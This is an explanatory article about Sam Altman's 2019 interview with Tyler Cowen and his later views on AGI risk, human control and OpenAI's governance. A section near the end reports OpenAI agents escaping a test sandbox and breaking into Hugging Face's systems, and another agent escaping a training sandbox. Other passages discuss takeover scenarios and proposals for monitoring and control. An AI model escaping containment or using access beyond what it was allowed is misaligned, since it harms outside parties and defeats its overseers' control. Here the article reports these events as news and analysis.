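# Sam Altman's 2019 conversation with Tyler Cowen on AGI and startups

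## What was the interview, and where did Altman stand in January 2019?

On 28 January 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator (YC), before an audience in San Francisco. Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler, released the recording and a full transcript a month later as its 61st episode, *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent* (2019). They spent most of the hour on venture capital, founders and cities, and a small part on artificial intelligence. Six weeks after the interview, Altman was chief executive of OpenAI, the organization that later built ChatGPT. Cowen interviewed him again on 17 October 2025, and the podcast released that episode in November (Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

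Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and blogs at Marginal Revolution. When he was a guest on Software Engineering Daily (2019) that January, the host introduced him partly by naming technology people he had interviewed, such as Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Cowen's show also has guests from outside technology. The episode before Altman's in the feed of Conversations with Tyler (2019) is with the psychologist Jordan Peterson.

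Altman was 33. He had grown up in St. Louis, dropped out of Stanford, and spent seven years on Loopt, an app that showed people where their friends were, until another company bought it. He became YC's president in 2014 and co-founded OpenAI in 2015, according to the host's introduction in STVP's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024), a talk at Stanford.

### An hour of quick questions

Cowen asks short questions and changes the subject often. He began with popular misconceptions about venture capital, then asked how Altman spots talent, how fast a good founder answers email, and whether Altman thinks of himself as a founder or a chief executive. As a game, Cowen then named fictional and historical people, and Altman judged whether YC would fund them. Altman said yes to Harry Potter, the young Napoleon, and Hyman Rickover, the admiral behind the US nuclear navy, but not to Austin Powers.

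Cowen turned to OpenAI only after the game, though Altman had already mentioned it in passing while talking about economic growth. In the transcript, everything from there to the audience questions is under the heading "On AI", though only the first two questions are about AI. Cowen asked how Altman could tell whether his money and time at OpenAI were well spent, and whether people with devices attached to them might outcompete machines. He then moved to universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone), and then to immigration, St. Louis, nuclear power, fusion, biology, schools, banking, crypto, housing and charter cities. He finished with questions about what he called the "Sam Altman production function", borrowing the economists' term for how a firm turns inputs into output to describe how a person gets things done.

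The audience then asked twelve questions, and two of Altman's answers dealt with AI. One person asked what the most important human work would be once machines think better than people. Another asked about fear and simple narratives in American life, and Altman ended his reply by saying he hoped OpenAI would work out how to tell "the positive AI story". His other remarks on AI were made in passing. On schools, he said that if AI really did put 80 percent of the world out of work, perhaps every child could have a great teacher. On Bay Area housing, he said that his beliefs about the timeline to artificial general intelligence made it hard to think about anything else. In total, AI takes up perhaps a tenth of the transcript.

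This format limits what the interview can show about Altman's views. He had come mainly to talk about startups, and he answered the AI questions live, in a few sentences each. Cowen did not press him on any of those answers and never asked what the timeline was.

Cowen seems to have seen the evening the same way. When he announced the episode in Marginal Revolution's *My Conversation with Sam Altman* (2019), he introduced Altman as "of Y Combinator and Open AI" but didn't list AI among the topics, which ranged from James Bond to Antarctica to the hunt for talent. The passage he quoted was about how YC runs its own business. "Hating Coworking", in the episode's title, refers to a rant against shared office space that someone requested over the iPad.

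### Y Combinator in early 2019

YC invests small sums in many very young startups and advises them in groups. Twice a year it took in a batch of companies, recently about 200 at a time, and invested $150,000 in each, as Y Combinator (2019) explained that March. The founders moved to Silicon Valley for a three-month program that ended with Demo Day, when they pitched to outside investors. Airbnb and Dropbox both went through the program. YC's co-founder Paul Graham took the name from programming. Altman told the audience that a Y combinator is a function that starts other functions, and that YC is "a company that starts other companies."

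By March 2019 YC had funded 1,900 companies, which it valued at around $150 billion combined. More than 12,000 startups applied for the winter batch, and YC accepted just over 200, fewer than one in fifty. Altman gave a rough figure of 25,000 applications a year on stage, which is consistent with that.

Altman wanted YC to be far larger. He told Cowen that it would find a way to grow by "another 10x and then another 10x after that" and would someday fund all the good companies in the world. He did not say what measure he was using. If he meant companies funded, the first tenfold increase would take YC from 400 a year to 4,000, about twice as many as it had backed in its whole history. The second would take it to 40,000, well above the number that then applied.

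### OpenAI before it had a product

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research company. When it announced its founding on 11 December 2015, it said it would advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning scientist, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly Stripe's chief technology officer, took the same post at OpenAI. The funders committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI also promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world.

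One of those funders was YC Research, YC's research arm. In *YC Changes*, a post on YC's site, Altman listed OpenAI among the four groups that YC Research was supporting, along with a basic income project. So Altman's two jobs overlapped from the start.

In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it on 10 April, and eight days later OpenAI's strategy and communications director presented it to a committee of Congress. OpenAI declared in the Charter that its primary duty was to humanity. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. It justified building the technology itself by arguing that a group that only advocated for safety, without working at the cutting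 edge, would have too little influence. It also warned that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less.

Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, pointed the committee to OpenAI's new algorithms, tools for other researchers, policy work, and a system that could beat human champions at the strategy game Dota 2, none of which was a product. In March 2019, after several years of work and more than three and a half years before ChatGPT, OpenAI (2019) had around 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy, and said it was focusing on new technology rather than anything commercial.

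When Altman spoke with Cowen, people who followed AI research knew OpenAI well, but most of the wider public apparently did not. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) says the lab "catapulted itself into the public eye" in February 2019, about two weeks after the interview.

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, and OpenAI's wording had already changed. In 2015 it wrote of AI that would reach human performance on "virtually every intellectual task". In the Charter it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is stricter in requiring systems to outperform people and act largely on their own, but looser in covering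 only "most" work and excluding work that nobody pays for.

Altman talked with Cowen about something close to superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks, though he did not use the word. He described OpenAI's work as building "true, superhuman artificial intelligence", and told the audience that people would build something "smarter than humans in every way". He said "AGI" twice that evening without defining it, and it is hard to tell whether he distinguished it from superintelligence.

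Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. People at OpenAI described this goal in different ways. On stage, Altman said only "safe". Clark told Congress that AI systems should act reliably and as their operators intend. In March 2019 OpenAI described its safety team's job as making sure that systems are "aligned with human values", which is a stricter goal because an operator can want things that are bad for everyone else.

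### January to March 2019

The interview fell at the start of six weeks in which both of Altman's organizations changed.

- **28 January:** Cowen and Altman record the conversation.
- **14 February:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model, and withholds the full version.
- **27 February:** The podcast releases the episode.
- **8 March:** YC announces that Altman is stepping down as president.
- **11 March:** OpenAI announces a capped-profit company (one that limits investors' returns, under a nonprofit's control) and lists Altman as chief executive.

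GPT-2 shows roughly how far the technology had come when Altman spoke of superhuman machines. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages only to predict the next word, and it could then write coherent paragraphs on almost any prompt. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects. It also repeated itself and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released a much smaller one and quoted the Charter's warning about publishing less. The model almost certainly existed on the night of the interview, but nobody outside OpenAI could have known to ask about it. Listeners heard the episode in late February, when GPT-2 was in the news, but the conversation took place before the announcement.

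Altman spoke that night as the head of YC. He said "we" about its plans, and when an audience member asked why a believer in startups would take over an existing firm, he replied that running YC was "a pretty good thing to do" for anyone with the option. Yet he had already said of OpenAI, "It is where I spend most of my time now." When Cowen asked how he would reinvent YC again, Altman asked whether Cowen meant him or "the next person", and Cowen said whoever it would be. This was the closest Altman came to discussing a successor, and he may only have been asking Cowen to clarify the question.

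The audience heard nothing about the coming changes. Clark told TechCrunch in March that OpenAI had been discussing the new structure with everyone involved "for more than a year", so at least one change was already well advanced. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose) replaced that structure in October 2025.

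Announcements about Altman's role at YC were inconsistent. YC's post of 8 March, as quoted in People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator’s President Sam Altman to step down*, said that he was "transitioning to Chairman", and Reuters reported the same. A 2024 copy of the post lacks that passage. On 20 May, Altman (2019) named Geoff Ralston as the new president and wrote that he himself would remain an adviser, but did not mention a chairmanship.

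Accounts differ on whether Altman left YC by choice. After OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, Noor Al-Sibai at Futurism relayed a Washington Post report, which cited three people familiar with the matter, that Graham had flown from Britain to dismiss him from YC. In May 2024, Graham denied that YC had fired Altman. He wrote that YC had told Altman to choose between YC and OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. The New Yorker reopened the question in April 2026, quoting Graham several times on whether Altman could be trusted. The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) then pointed out that YC owns a stake in OpenAI, which bears on how much weight Graham's denial can carry.

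## How dangerous did Altman think AGI was, and what does he say now?

Cowen asked how Altman could tell whether his money and time at OpenAI were well spent, and assumed that the organization existed to prevent an "odd sort of event". Altman replied that OpenAI was working more to make a good event happen than to prevent a bad one, but he never said how he could tell.

Altman said the job was to build superhuman AI, make sure it is safe, let people keep their autonomy and a system of government they like, and spread the benefits fairly. He called parts of this "scary" but didn't say which. He spent longer on the upside. Earlier in the evening he had called sustainable economic growth almost always a moral good, and he predicted that AI would produce more of it than all previous technology put together.

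Cowen had grounds for his assumption. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that even a machine that wasn't hostile might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal, because it didn't care about them. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) traces OpenAI's creation to the same worry, that a very capable AI could escape human control.

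Altman's 2019 statement is consistent with his 2015 view, because a technology can carry both the largest risk and the largest benefit. But a listener couldn't tell from his answer to Cowen that he had once considered AI more likely than an engineered virus to kill every human.

In his answer about housing, Altman brought up AGI's timing without giving a date, and said he had not thought deeply about solving any problem other than AGI in the last few years. He also predicted a bigger wave of technology than any before it, "unless the world gets destroyed in a very short term", but did not elaborate.

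Altman wanted to tell "the positive AI story" because he thought the tech industry had failed to describe a future in which everyone wins. He said that pessimism is easier to sell and that demagogues win elections with it, so he wanted the industry to learn from Hollywood. He was talking about politics and persuasion, and he did not claim that the positive story was more likely to come true.

### Chess and merging with machines

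Cowen also asked about people with devices attached to them, and Altman answered with an example from chess. He said that for a short period after programs began beating people, a human and a program together could beat a program alone. The program would suggest six moves and the human would pick the best. Then the programs improved, and the human started making the team worse.

When a human and a chess program play as a team, the human helps only by correctly overruling the program. As the program improves, fewer of the human's corrections are right, until the average one does harm. The human then does best by accepting the program's first choice every time, and so contributes nothing. Altman expected this to happen well beyond chess. He told Cowen that biology limits the size of a brain, but engineers can build a very large computer with fast links between its chips. He suspected that "many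 versions of that merge" of human and machine would turn out no better than the machine alone.

The analogy works best for tasks with a clear measure of success. The rules of chess fix the goal, so the human partner can contribute only good moves. In most of life, somebody also has to decide what to aim for, and calculating better doesn't settle that. Six years later, Altman used chess to make a gentler point in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He told Cowen that the best players don't mind that AI is far better than they are, because they care about beating the person across the table.

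In December 2017, about a year before the first interview, Altman had been much keener on merging. In a blog post called "The Merge", he wrote that it had already begun, through phones and social media, and that a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will fight, so it would be better to be on one team. The chess argument doesn't refute this, since a merged human could be slower than a pure machine and still be at peace with it. But on stage in 2019, he presented merging as one of several possible futures. He said a version with no way to opt out probably sounded cool to many people in the room and "terrifying to 99 percent of people on Earth."

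He has since returned to the idea by co-founding Merge Labs, a company to connect brains with computers. It launched publicly in January 2026 with OpenAI among its investors. If biology is the bottleneck, as he told Cowen, a better connection to the brain won't let people keep pace with AI for long. It might still help them direct AI, and the company lists human agency among its aims, alongside ability and experience.

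### Probes and two-way doors

Following up on Altman's answer about chess, an audience member asked about the most important human work. Altman replied, "Love, creativity, how we treat each other," then added, "I don't know." He said people would still make many decisions about how to build a system that outthinks them, but they would make them only once, "when the von Neumann probes launch from Earth".

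A von Neumann probe is a hypothetical spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds and sends them onward. Altman worried that a mistake in the probes' instructions might be corrected too late or never, because no message can travel faster than light. "You better have gotten it right," he said. If the probes left at 99 percent of the speed of light and someone on Earth found a mistake a year later, a correction sent by radio that day would take 99 years to catch them. Because the universe is expanding, no message could ever reach probes that had gone far enough.

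He said people might choose, for example, to keep Earth and everything within 100 light-years for humans and give AI the rest of the universe. He added that he should not be the one to decide.

Earlier the same evening, Altman had sounded far more relaxed about decisions. When Cowen asked how he would reinvent YC again, he said that most things in life are "two-way doors", meaning that you can go through and come back. Jeff Bezos used the same image when he told Amazon's shareholders to make reversible decisions quickly and irreversible ones slowly. On that reading, Altman's two remarks are consistent, because he said "most things", and reorganizing a startup investor is far easier to reverse than setting the goals of machines that nobody can call back.

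An ordinary AI release is harder to place. OpenAI adopted iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public and correcting faults as use reveals them. Altman told the journalist Connie Loizos in January 2023 that it was better to introduce people and institutions to the technology gradually, while the stakes were fairly low, than to "drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reports that the two men defended learning from experience the following year, after two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. They wrote that "there's no proven playbook" for reaching AGI. Jan Leike, one of the leaders who resigned, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

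Iterative deployment relies on each release being reversible, which is reasonable if each step is small and people can still fix a failure. But in the same 2023 interview, Altman said AGI needed its own safety standards because "the irreversible situations are so easy to imagine". A month later, OpenAI wrote that it might have to change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

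So the policy and the answer about probes apply to different decisions, at least in principle. But many reversible steps can add up to something irreversible, because people come to depend on each new system and competitors build on it. A dangerous system can also do damage during testing, before any user has had the chance to find a fault. OpenAI ran into this problem in July 2026.

### From "lights out" to *The Gentle Singularity*

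Altman's starkest public warnings since 2015 came in 2023, just after ChatGPT made him famous. He told Loizos that the good case was so good it was hard to imagine, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In the short term, he was more worried about people accidentally misusing a powerful system than about an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He also suggested that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed a lot about themselves when they described what AGI would be like.

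In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That month he also wrote with Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that the systems they feared would have "power beyond any technology yet created", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

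Two years later Altman sounded calm. He wrote in "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay, that the takeoff toward superintelligence had started and was less strange than people had expected. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) mocks the essay for treating AI as "all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman did write that developers must solve alignment and that whole classes of jobs would disappear. But he gave the dangers only a few lines in an essay about abundance, and he did not mention extinction.

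When Altman spoke with Cowen again that October, he had a new fear, that models could "accidentally take over the world". He said most people who think about AI safety worry about bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately takes over, but he found an accidental takeover scarier. If everyone talks to the same model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it might subtly talk people into something without anyone, or the model itself, intending it.

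Cowen doubted this scenario. He said that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade", and that he worried about this less than many of his friends did. Altman replied, "I hope you're right." Cowen's experience is of one person trying to change another's mind, whereas Altman's scenario needs only a small push on a huge number of people in the same direction. By Altman's count, a tenth of the world was using ChatGPT each week, but he offered no evidence that the drift was happening, only a remark someone had once made to him about propaganda.

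SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes him telling a podcaster in August, "Society and the model will evolve together." He meant this as a hopeful description of people steering AI. It is also hard to reconcile with the fear he expressed in October 2025, when he described nearly the same process as a way people might lose control without noticing.

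Altman also returned to the probes at the end of the conversation, when Cowen asked which question he would most like an expert to settle. Altman described a superintelligence that is finished, tested and ready to improve itself and send probes to the stars, and asked what you should type in as the prompt. He had thought hard about this when someone offered to put a question to the Dalai Lama for him, and he still had no answer.

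### The Hugging Face break-in and the autumn of 2026

Altman was already hedging more before the summer of 2026. In *Our principles*, a post of 26 April, Altman (2026) promised "widespread flourishing" but warned that the outcome was "not guaranteed". Then in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) recounts that the AI escaped its sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep it off outside systems, before the break-in and returned an answer afterwards.

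The agents were taking a test, and they got through another company's defenses while trying to find an answer. No person was misusing them, and nothing suggests that they had decided to be evil. This is closer to the danger Altman described in 2015 than to the accidental misuse that worried him most in 2023.

Altman called the incident OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune. He played it down in an interview with Axios on 2 September, pointing instead to the overall speed of progress (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*). "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said. He expected progress on alignment and safety to set OpenAI's pace "from here on". But he also said that it had "all gone quite well so far" and that he didn't want to go "too doomer".

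Nine days later he went further. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports him saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop. He told Shontell that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it. This calls for a test before training begins, whereas iterative deployment puts the main test after release, in the hands of users.

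By then he had also discussed, at a staff meeting, a joint voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after another agent escaped a training sandbox.

In October he told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI*, adds that Altman was talking about hacks, scams and misuse, and that he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. Headlines made this sound like a retreat, but he was saying he would tolerate harms that people can recover from, which is the same idea as the two-way door.

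At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Altman said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly talked about, or even argued for, handing control to AI. He and Brockman both thought this a "terrible idea", though EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) notes that they disagreed about the risks and the precautions.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published a proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that human empowerment is the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never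 build superintelligence than lose control of the future by building it.

They wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman, who in 2019 had taken it as given that people would build something smarter than themselves in every way and asked only how, was now asking how much smarter it should be.

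To track progress, OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, then taking the exponential. A model that always gave the right word a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for it a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most of what models can do comes from this kind of prediction. Labs can use perplexity to compare models, but it is less clear how they could use it to measure a model's distance from people, who are worse than even small language models at guessing the next word.

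OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post sets no level for that limit, assigns no one to check compliance and includes no penalty for a lab that ignores it. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, calls it a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits" in his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*.

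### New evidence or a new audience?

A generous reading is that Altman changes his mind when the facts change. He began to worry about persuasion after OpenAI had dealt with users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and he talked much more about loss of control after his own company's agents had escaped. Some of what followed involved sacrifices. OpenAI stopped training its best models, and Altman told Shontell that a stock market listing would be "ill-timed" and would wait until 2027. Brockman said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers from new features to safety after the break-in, as InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026) reports.

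Others think he says what suits the moment. He wrote about extinction when he had no AI lab to run and about a positive story when he was building one. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, observes with some sarcasm that his call for limits came within hours of a long essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the rival lab Anthropic. Amodei specified a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model and a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reports that Altman had said at DealBook that he didn't know whether Anthropic's own approach was safe.

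In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores describes tech companies that say one thing and pay lobbyists to do "the very opposite". His example is OpenAI's work against mandatory outside audits in several states. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, is impatient with the question of what Altman believes, because tech executives benefit when the public debates their characters instead of regulating their companies.

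In the 2019 interview, Altman gave the cheerful answer about OpenAI's purpose and the grim one about the probes to the same audience on the same evening, which makes it harder to attribute all the differences in what he says to his audience. For eleven years he has said both that AI could be wonderful and that it could go irreversibly wrong, but he varies which he puts first. His choice often suits his interests. But a wish to please doesn't explain two changes in policy well, the September pause and the demand for a safety case before training, unless the pause hurt OpenAI less than it seemed to. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but has given no figure.

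## Who did he say should decide about AGI and share its gains?

Altman discussed the decision on how people would live alongside an AI smarter than they are. "I do know I should not get to make it by myself," he told the 2019 audience. As an example, he described a deal in which people would keep only the space within 100 light-years of Earth and give up the rest. That region holds perhaps 15,000 stars, while the Milky Way has at least 100 billion.

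Altman left the choice to "we as humans, as a whole", according to the Conversations with Tyler transcript, but named no body to make it and no procedure, such as a vote or a treaty. He also didn't explain how people would hold the AI to the deal. They couldn't enforce terms against something far more capable than themselves, so the deal would last only if somebody had built the AI to keep it. That gives a lot of power to whoever builds the AI and whoever controls the builder.

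Altman had been more specific in 2016, when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI has never held such an election. In 2023 its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI, but it didn't commit to following the results.

By October 2025 Altman had a different way to involve everyone. He told Cowen that the world would most likely get much better if OpenAI put "a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody", made it cheap, and let people work out what to do with it. This would spread power through many private choices, roughly as a market does, but it helps less with a choice that humanity can make only once. At the end of that conversation, Altman asked what you should type into a finished superintelligence. He assumed that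 one person would be at the keyboard and didn't ask who had picked that person.

### The joint-stock corporation and the profit cap

In 2019 Altman called the joint-stock corporation, a company that many investors own through shares, the most important invention of the Industrial Revolution. He said governments granted companies a "second-order mini sovereignty" and enforced it, so that large groups of people who contributed money, labor or risk could work toward a common goal.

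This is doubtful as history, since Britain restricted joint-stock companies from 1720 to 1825 and most early factory owners worked in families or partnerships. His account fits canals and railways better. It also leaves out people who own no shares but are affected by what a company does. They depend on the law to protect them, or on promises the company has written into its structure.

OpenAI tried the second approach with the capped-profit company it announced that March. Any profit above investors' and employees' limits would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if their share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did couldn't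 vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

OpenAI justified the change by saying it needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. In October 2019 Altman said it would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Vanian, 2019). By then Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Microsoft and other backers wanted a financial return and wouldn't donate such sums (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would refuse to license anything if doing so went against its mission.

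A cap of 100 times an investor's money would hardly ever affect an ordinary startup investment. It mattered only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, which was the situation its founders had in mind. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and Altman said in 2021 that these were in "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 8 times the investment would pass 100 times after 14 years.

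### What the court records show

Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had betrayed the nonprofit he helped found. Records from the case show that OpenAI's leaders were discussing a for-profit company more than a year before Altman's conversation with Cowen.

In September 2017 Sutskever, writing for himself and Brockman, told Musk and Altman that the structure under discussion gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email he told Altman that they didn't understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. So colleagues had raised the question of one-person control with Altman 16 months before he said that the decision shouldn't be his alone.

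That month Shivon Zilis, who later sat on OpenAI's board, told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit. Two months later Brockman wrote privately that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that a judge cited both documents when she let the case go to trial. PC Gamer quotes more of Brockman's note: "If three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." A B corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose. The note is strong evidence that Brockman saw the problem, but it doesn't show what Altman thought, and Brockman may have been arguing with himself rather than recording a settled view.

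In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken a promise, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. OpenAI maintained that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

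### Five days in November 2023

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer that no one person should be trusted with this technology. "The board can fire me," he said. "I think that's important."

Five months later, on 17 November, the board did fire him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Five days after his removal, Altman was set to return as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

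The directors had the legal power that the 2019 design gave them. The employees had shares they were about to sell at a high price, and Microsoft had the money and the computers. Once both sided with Altman, the board could keep him out only by risking the company's collapse. The board also gave the staff very little explanation, which can't have helped.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair blamed a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." The allegations of manipulation raised again at Musk's trial are still largely unresolved, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Whoever was right, the board that Altman had pointed to as a check on him failed the first time it tried to act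 as one.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI then explored ending the nonprofit's control altogether, but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. When the deal closed, according to OpenAI, the ownership was:

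| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Microsoft | about 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

Later fundraising has probably changed these percentages. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

Removing the caps matters most if AGI makes OpenAI extremely rich. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old caps had limited investors and employees to $500 billion in total. If OpenAI paid out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would get $104 billion with a 26 percent stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9.5 trillion under the caps, but would get only $2.6 trillion with the stake. The Foundation gave up most of the gains from extreme success in return for a share of smaller payouts, though the warrant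 would restore some of what it gave up.

OpenAI argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that its restructure keeps the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". Ordinary shares make it easier to raise money, and the Foundation still appoints every director of the company. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Foundation was badly underpaid. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* summarizes his argument that a fair price would have left it with more than half of the company.

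Other critics doubt the Foundation's independence. Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". At the closing, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year. This overlap seems to me a bigger weakness than the size of the stake, because the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors means little if nearly the same people sit on both boards.

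The Foundation's money is also mostly on paper. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about 0.025 percent of its assets, though it had received most of them only in late October.

Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company, but he still has a financial interest in its decisions. He held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as the fusion firm Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which have since signed large deals with OpenAI, according to Musk's lawyers and trial evidence described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

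In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not set a date, according to Wehner (2026) in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. A listing would bring OpenAI closer to the joint-stock corporation that Altman admired. The public could buy shares and gain some say in the company, but the Foundation would still choose the directors unless OpenAI changed that rule too.

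### What should governments do?

In his 2019 answer, Altman gave governments no particular role in AI. His enthusiasm for the corporation depended on governments enforcing the rules. But when Cowen asked about crypto, Altman thought it would be "cool" to have a currency network "more powerful than any government on Earth" that could redistribute money outside state control.

In May 2023 he asked the Senate for regulation, proposing safety tests, outside audits, and an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. This looks like a change of position. Licensing a developer is different from approving each product, but in 2023 he had suggested licensing or testing for the release of powerful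 models as well as their development. By 2025 Washington had a new administration that was more worried about China than about AI accidents.

Altman was still open to some rules in October 2025, when he told Cowen that most AI agents needed no oversight, but that one with a serious chance of copying itself across the internet and emptying bank accounts might need some. He has consistently focused on AI with dangerous capabilities, but has changed his view of how much power the government should have over it.

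Cowen also asked who would cover the losses if AI went wrong, since the US government helps insure nuclear plants. Altman expected the government to be "the insurer of last resort" for AI because the economic effects would be so large, but he didn't want it writing OpenAI's policies. He added that the social contract might have to change significantly, and that he could see the government having strong opinions about AI companies as a result.

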